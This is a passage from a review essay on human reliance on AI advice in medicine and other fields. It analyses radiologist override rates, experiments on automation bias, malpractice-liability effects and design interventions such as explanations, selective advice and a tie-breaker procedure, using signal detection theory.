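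Even then, the two explanations overlap. A radiologist who learns that the AI is usually right has good reason to reject fewer of its flags, but if they can't tell which flags are wrong, they will also accept more false alarms. Learning the AI's average accuracy lowers c, which may be the right response to a good AI but doesn't make resistance more selective. Resistance becomes more selective if they learn where the AI goes wrong, for example that it mistakes a certain artefact for a clot, because this raises d′.

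The hospital data give only indirect evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Of the patients who had a first scan with the AI, 3.8% had another within 30 days. Among those whose first scan the AI had flagged and a radiologist had rejected the flag, the AI and the radiologist agreed that the second scan showed no clot in 65% of cases and a clot in 31%. This is weak evidence that about two thirds of the rejections were right, because the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, whose doctors presumably had some reason to scan them again. A clean second scan also doesn't prove that the first was clean. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both seen a clot the first time, they both saw one again in only 36% of follow-up scans, perhaps because treatment had dissolved many of the clots.

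Diagnoses rose less than the fall in rejections would suggest. If the AI kept flagging about 10.7% of scans, an 18-point fall in rejections should have added almost two diagnoses per hundred scans, whether or not those diagnoses were correct. But radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards. Something else probably also changed. More of the patients came from emergency departments, many of the radiologists were different, and the AI may have raised fewer false alarms over time, which would have reduced rejections without any change in the radiologists' judgement.

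Most radiologists also had little opportunity to learn from their own cases. The AI flagged about 6,700 scans, an average of about 36 for each of the 187 radiologists who signed reports in that period, though the busiest saw far more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI, and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists, to estimate the AI's effects on diagnostic skill and patients' health. The fall from 30% to 12% is good evidence that experts' resistance can fade quickly, but without those estimates it does little to show whether the change was justified.

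### Physicians who could see every outcome

Learning should be easiest when people see the outcome of each decision immediately. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that provided this feedback, with 105 and 118 participants who were recruited online and said they were doctors. Each participant decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The classification was false, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

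| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

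In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, so six or seven fewer patients recovered. In the second, the drug was useless, and the average physician gave it to 11 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients. About eight of those 11 would have recovered, and about 13 of the 19 left untreated, which is the same rate. The physicians had this evidence that the drug was useless but still rated it close to moderately effective.

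Part of the error may come from how participants understood the question. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% who recovered after treatment. Someone who seldom withholds a drug sees few untreated recoveries to compare with that figure, and may simply report it. But this reading of the question can't explain why ratings for the two groups differed by about 20 points when the recovery rates were identical.

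The physicians' behaviour made the false classification harder to detect. Because they believed it, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, saw more recoveries after treatment in that group, and could take this as confirmation. A radiologist who accepts nearly every flag similarly makes the AI's mistakes harder to detect, because she has given up the independent judgements that might have exposed them.

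Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. The experiments also did not compare the AI with a human classifier. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users with a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to AI, so the physicians may have trusted the labels themselves rather than AI in particular. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how many patients they treated. The results are still a reason not to assume that experience alone will correct misplaced trust, because few clinics give feedback as fast or as complete as the experiments did.

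### Training in the use of AI

Doctors may defer to AI because nobody has taught them how it fails. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

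Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 points below the first group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been closer to 40 points among physicians who read the faulty advice.

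Some of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how often wrong advice misled physicians who would have been right on their own. It also had no group without training. Trained physicians were still misled by the AI's errors, but they might have done worse without the course.

### An adviser that suddenly gets worse

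Experts who accept an AI's advice because of its good record also have to notice when the advice gets worse. Chong and colleagues (2022) tested this in chess, with participants who were not chess professionals, and Liu reanalysed the results. For each of 30 positions, 100 participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time in the first 20 positions and 20% of the time in the last ten. For the other group, the order was reversed.

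In the group whose AI deteriorated, the share of good final moves was 0.696 in the ten positions before the change. It fell to 0.208 in the next five and rose to 0.328 in the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion got no worse, so the advice must have caused the fall.

The first two figures are consistent with people accepting advice indiscriminately. Someone who took the AI's move in 81% of positions, whether it was good or bad, and chose well in 24% of the others would score 0.696 with the good adviser and 0.208 with the bad one. Other combinations of percentages would also fit, so the two figures can't confirm this explanation. But the sharp fall in score shows that few participants were filtering out bad moves when the AI began to suggest them.

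They adapted somewhat within ten positions, but of the 48 people in this group who had done well enough beforehand to allow a comparison, only about four got back to 90% of their earlier performance. Stronger players would probably have noticed sooner, because they could have seen what was wrong with the suggested moves. But this AI went from mostly right to mostly wrong, which is easy to notice. Users would find it much harder to notice a medical AI's accuracy slipping from 90% to 80% after a hospital buys a new scanner.

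### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors may also accept more AI advice because rejecting it could count against them in court. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in a similar case about a missed lung cancer (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026).

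Doctors are penalized for rejecting a flag that later proves right. Rejecting a false alarm harms nobody and leads to no lawsuit, but doctors must decide without knowing which kind of flag they have. The legally safest course is therefore to accept more flags, including wrong ones.

Signal detection theory shows how strongly this could affect someone who can't judge the advice well. The best threshold is

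c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the odds that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the cost of accepting wrong advice and divided by the cost of rejecting right advice. If the chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed rises from 56% to 73%, the cost of rejecting right advice rises by 30%. With a d′ of 0.43, this lowers the best c by 0.61, enough to take people from the pooled adoption rates of 34% and 20% to about 58% and 41%. With a d′ of 2, it lowers c by only 0.13. Real doctors don't set their thresholds so precisely or think only about lawsuits. But the formula explains why a moderate change in incentives could greatly alter how much advice experts accept when they have little else to go on.

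Bernstein told Axios that one concern is more defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. This would push doctors towards following AI, while the loss of colleagues' respect gives them a reason to avoid it. No study has measured whether fear of lawsuits changes how often practising radiologists accept AI flags, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues name it as a possible reason for the fall in rejections. Workload is another possible reason, since the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. If tiredness made radiologists defer, they should have accepted more flags at night. They rejected 15.4% on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, but chance could explain the difference.

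Legal pressure to follow AI advice may extend beyond juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, examined systems in which court-appointed experts decide who is liable. They note that legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI, but American experiments found that jurors were harsher on doctors who rejected its advice.

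Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew what proportion of the AI's negative results were wrong. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment with 282 participants, in which the radiologist rejected a correct flag from the AI. The radiologist had read the scan either once, with the AI, or twice, first without it and then with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after the single reading and 53% after the double reading.

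Reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer may protect the doctor in court more than it protects the patient. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. But in the mammography experiment with altered categories, radiologists who first read the mammograms on their own followed the AI's errors almost as often as those who saw its answer from the start.

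## Designs meant to improve how people use AI advice

Many designs aim to improve how people use AI advice. One asks doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's, but this made no significant difference to scores in the trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. Others change what the AI displays, how often it gives advice, or who sees its answer.

A design can raise accuracy by helping people tell right advice from wrong (a higher d′) or by making them more willing to accept both kinds (a lower c). Distinguishing these effects requires separate adoption rates for right and wrong advice. The pooled rates are 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice. Removing the general reluctance to accept advice would raise them to 58% and 42%, while raising d′ to 1 without changing that reluctance would move them to 45% and 13%.

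### Splitting the advice by type of data

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge advice better when they can see its components. The 240 participants, recruited in Germany and Austria, had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed every car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and half saw all three verdicts. Half of each group also got written explanations. According to three car experts, the combined verdict was right on 75% of the listings.

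| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only, no explanation | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| All three verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |
| Everyone who saw one verdict | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Everyone who saw three verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |

The fullest display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants who saw it overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8% for the plainest display. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Between the plainest display and the fullest, the z-score for following right advice rose from z(0.678) = 0.46 to z(0.774) = 0.75, and the z-score for following wrong advice rose from z(0.562) = 0.16 to z(0.646) = 0.37. The gap between the two, d′, rose by 0.07, from 0.31 to 0.38, with a margin of error of roughly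 ±0.27. The fall in c was much larger than its margin of error. If c had fallen as it did but d′ had stayed at 0.31, accuracy would still have risen by about four of the five percentage points.

Splitting the verdict by itself had no visible effect on d′, as the last two rows show. The fullest display also included explanations, so the small rise in d′, if real, may have come from those.

Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so these rates cover all listings, not only those where the person and the AI disagreed, and aren't comparable with the pooled 0.43. Someone who ignored the AI and priced 56% of cars correctly would "follow" 56% of right advice and 44% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.30. The participants may have contributed only a modest knowledge of cars.

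When the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, displaying them separately led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0% rather than 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0% rather than 37.5%). When the two disagreed, displaying them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the combined verdict was right equally often in both situations, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. Participants seem to have treated them as two independent opinions, much as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment double-counted evidence they shared with the AI.

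In ordinary use, disagreement between the components may well be a sign of error, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback. In the experiment, disagreement was not a sign of error, and participants got no feedback.

### Explaining the advice

Designers most often try to help people judge AI advice by adding explanations. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results in the experiments they reviewed, and they note that researchers have often reported that explanations cause over-reliance.

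Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, four of which included conditions with explanations of the AI's advice. These 16 conditions covered more than 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people. The explanations highlighted influential words in a review, for example, or marked suspicious features of a mole. Neither d′, which explanations would ideally raise, nor c changed consistently compared with plain advice. In the one dataset with medical experts, 116 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with the AI's verdict alone and then with its explanation as well. Adding the explanation did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

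In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the most accurate group saw the AI's label and a statement of its overall accuracy. They did about two percentage points better than people who saw the label with a heatmap of the words behind it, though that difference could be due to chance, and about five points better than people who saw the label with example reviews. A statement of overall accuracy has no information about individual reviews, so it can't help people spot particular errors, but it can persuade them to accept more advice. Accepting more advice would help here because the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own were right 51% of the time.

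Designers can also leave out the recommendation and help people weigh the evidence for and against their own hypotheses. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who use such a system keep decision thresholds close to those they have without AI. This may stop them drifting towards the AI's answer, but the result concerns their bias, not their ability to discriminate.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

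Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then switch. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. On two of the eight decisions, which the researchers picked at random, this group saw "No advice available" instead. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to measure acceptance.

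| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses is statistically significant. The pauses seem to have prevented a decline in acceptance among the confident participants. When their first choice was poor, their acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later if the AI advised every time, but went from 61% to 67% with the selective AI.

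The researchers' explanation is that weighing advice tires people who trust their own judgement, and that pauses give them a rest. The confident participants did report less mental effort with the selective AI (2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about two of the 15 extra points of acceptance.

The AI only ever recommended one of the two good options, so all the extra acceptance was of right advice. Participants never had the chance to reject bad advice, which means d′ can't be calculated. Wolczynski and colleagues instead compared cases where the advice would improve the participant's answer with cases where the first choice was already good and switching made no difference. Among the confident participants, the selective AI multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 2.6 when the advice would improve the answer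 (p = 0.055) and by about 1.6 when switching made no difference. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

These "experts" were also self-rated. Participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to the selective AI, but the accuracy of their first choices did not. Senior doctors usually have both skill and confidence, so they might respond the same way, but a 15-minute session with online volunteers is weak evidence that they would.

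A real system would withhold advice where it was most likely to be wrong, so people would have fewer errors to judge. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this kind of selective advice with clinicians. Among the 78 who had used decision-support tools before, the AI's advice lowered accuracy by 9 points, and selective advice restored all the lost accuracy. Among the 181 who hadn't, advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, and selective advice restored only 3. With selective advice, this second group's false negative rate was also 13 points higher than with no AI. Some of them may have taken the absence of advice to mean that nothing was wrong.

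### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require anyone to judge advice. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and it has four steps:

1. A person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI decides the same case separately.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

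When there are only two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person needs to review only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

Across the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). It did better in every dataset, though by only 0.2 points on beer reviews. The gains were 3.3 and 4.7 points in the two sets of dermatologists, though the second set was small enough that chance could explain its gain. They were 1.1 points for non-expert endoscopists and 2.2 for experts. The researchers only simulated the procedure, by pairing up answers that people had given without AI. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was in dispute, and might take more care over it or try to guess which answer was the AI's.

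The procedure would have required a second person in 20% of cases for the expert endoscopists and in 49% for the judges of hotel reviews. A clinic where one doctor reads each scan would have to find the extra hours, but the procedure would save time where two doctors already read every scan, as in standard Swedish breast screening.

#### What the tie-breaker gets wrong

The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which people adopted right advice that they saw directly. But when the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for direct advice. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was therefore hardly any better with the procedure (d′ = 0.48) than with direct advice (d′ = 0.43). The procedure mostly replaced a strong leaning against the AI (c = 0.63) with a moderate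 leaning towards it (c = −0.31).

The tie-breakers solve the case rather than judge the AI, and they do badly where the AI is wrong because cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too. They still improved accuracy overall, because the AI was right in most disagreements. In every hundred cases, they gained about eight right answers by siding with the AI more often and lost about four.

By a rough calculation from the pooled figures, people who saw the advice were right in about 73.5% of cases and the procedure in about 77%. The AI alone was also right in 77%. In some datasets the procedure did better than the AI and in others worse, and a simple formula shows when to expect which. If p is each person's accuracy, q is the AI's, and errors are independent, the procedure beats the AI alone only when

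(p / (1 − p))² > q / (1 − q)

The procedure helps only if the square of the person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. People who are right 70% of the time have odds of 2.3, which squares to 5.4, so the AI must be right less than about 84% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, people would have to be right 81% of the time. As systems improve, the second person will overrule right answers more often. The procedure would still guarantee that at least one person had reached every final answer independently, which direct advice does not.

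The results depended on how accurate the tie-breaker was. With tie-breakers from the most accurate third of people, the procedure beat direct advice by 17 points for the least accurate first readers and by 5.6 for the most accurate. With tie-breakers from the least accurate third, it did one to three points worse than direct advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every case first and send only the disputed ones to a senior colleague, who would not need an opinion about the AI.

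Direct advice could sometimes match the procedure without extra readers. On the hotel reviews, people would only have had to accept more of the AI's advice, because it was far better than they were. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and c was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in d′ would have let direct advice match the procedure.

### Confidence signals, feedback and training

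Some designs do seem to make people more likely to follow the AI when it is right and less likely when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports this effect from displaying the AI's confidence and from having the AI ask the user questions. Mishra and colleagues likewise point out that the measures that helped people tell right advice from wrong in earlier work told them how likely the AI was to be right in the case at hand, or where it tends to be inaccurate. Such signals are evidence about the particular answer, while most explanations only describe how the AI arrived at it.

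*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 85% of the time but gives no indication of its confidence, the person can reach 85% by always following it. Another AI is right only 80% of the time, but it reports high confidence in 60 cases out of 100 and is right in 98% of those. In the other 40, it reports low confidence and is right about half the time. Someone who follows this AI when its confidence is high and otherwise decides alone will be right in about 87% of cases. This assumes that the person does as well on the AI's low-confidence cases as on the rest, which is generous. The user then doesn't have to work out which advice is reliable, only to act on the AI's reported confidence.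 The endoscopists in the colonoscopy study did something like this when they accepted more of the diagnoses that looked confident.

People can learn from feedback which AI adviser to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an answer. On the first four questions, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who got no feedback followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

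The effect is large, but it reflects the adviser's record rather than the quality of a given piece of advice. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that true arguments persuaded people more than false ones, and only when people had been very confident of their first answer. A good record raised acceptance about as much when the model stated an answer as when it argued for one, so participants may have learned a cue without weighing the arguments. For a doctor with a single AI that is mostly right, learning its record would mainly lower c. The participants in the first of these experiments were psychology students, not professionals.

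No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used training or feedback to improve experts' own ability to tell right advice from wrong. Qazi and colleagues studied physicians who had taken a course, and Vinas and colleagues gave physicians feedback, but neither study provides evidence that the course or feedback improved this ability.

A suitable trial need not be very large. Researchers could teach a random half of a group of radiologists which kinds of image a particular AI gets wrong, then have everyone read new scans, answering once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterward. At the pooled rates, detecting a rise of 0.5 in d′ would take roughly 230 disagreements with wrong advice in each half, and at least as many with right advice. Disagreements with wrong advice made up 13% of cases, so each half would need about 1,800 readings, or 60 radiologists reading 30 scans each. The number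 needed would be somewhat higher in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.
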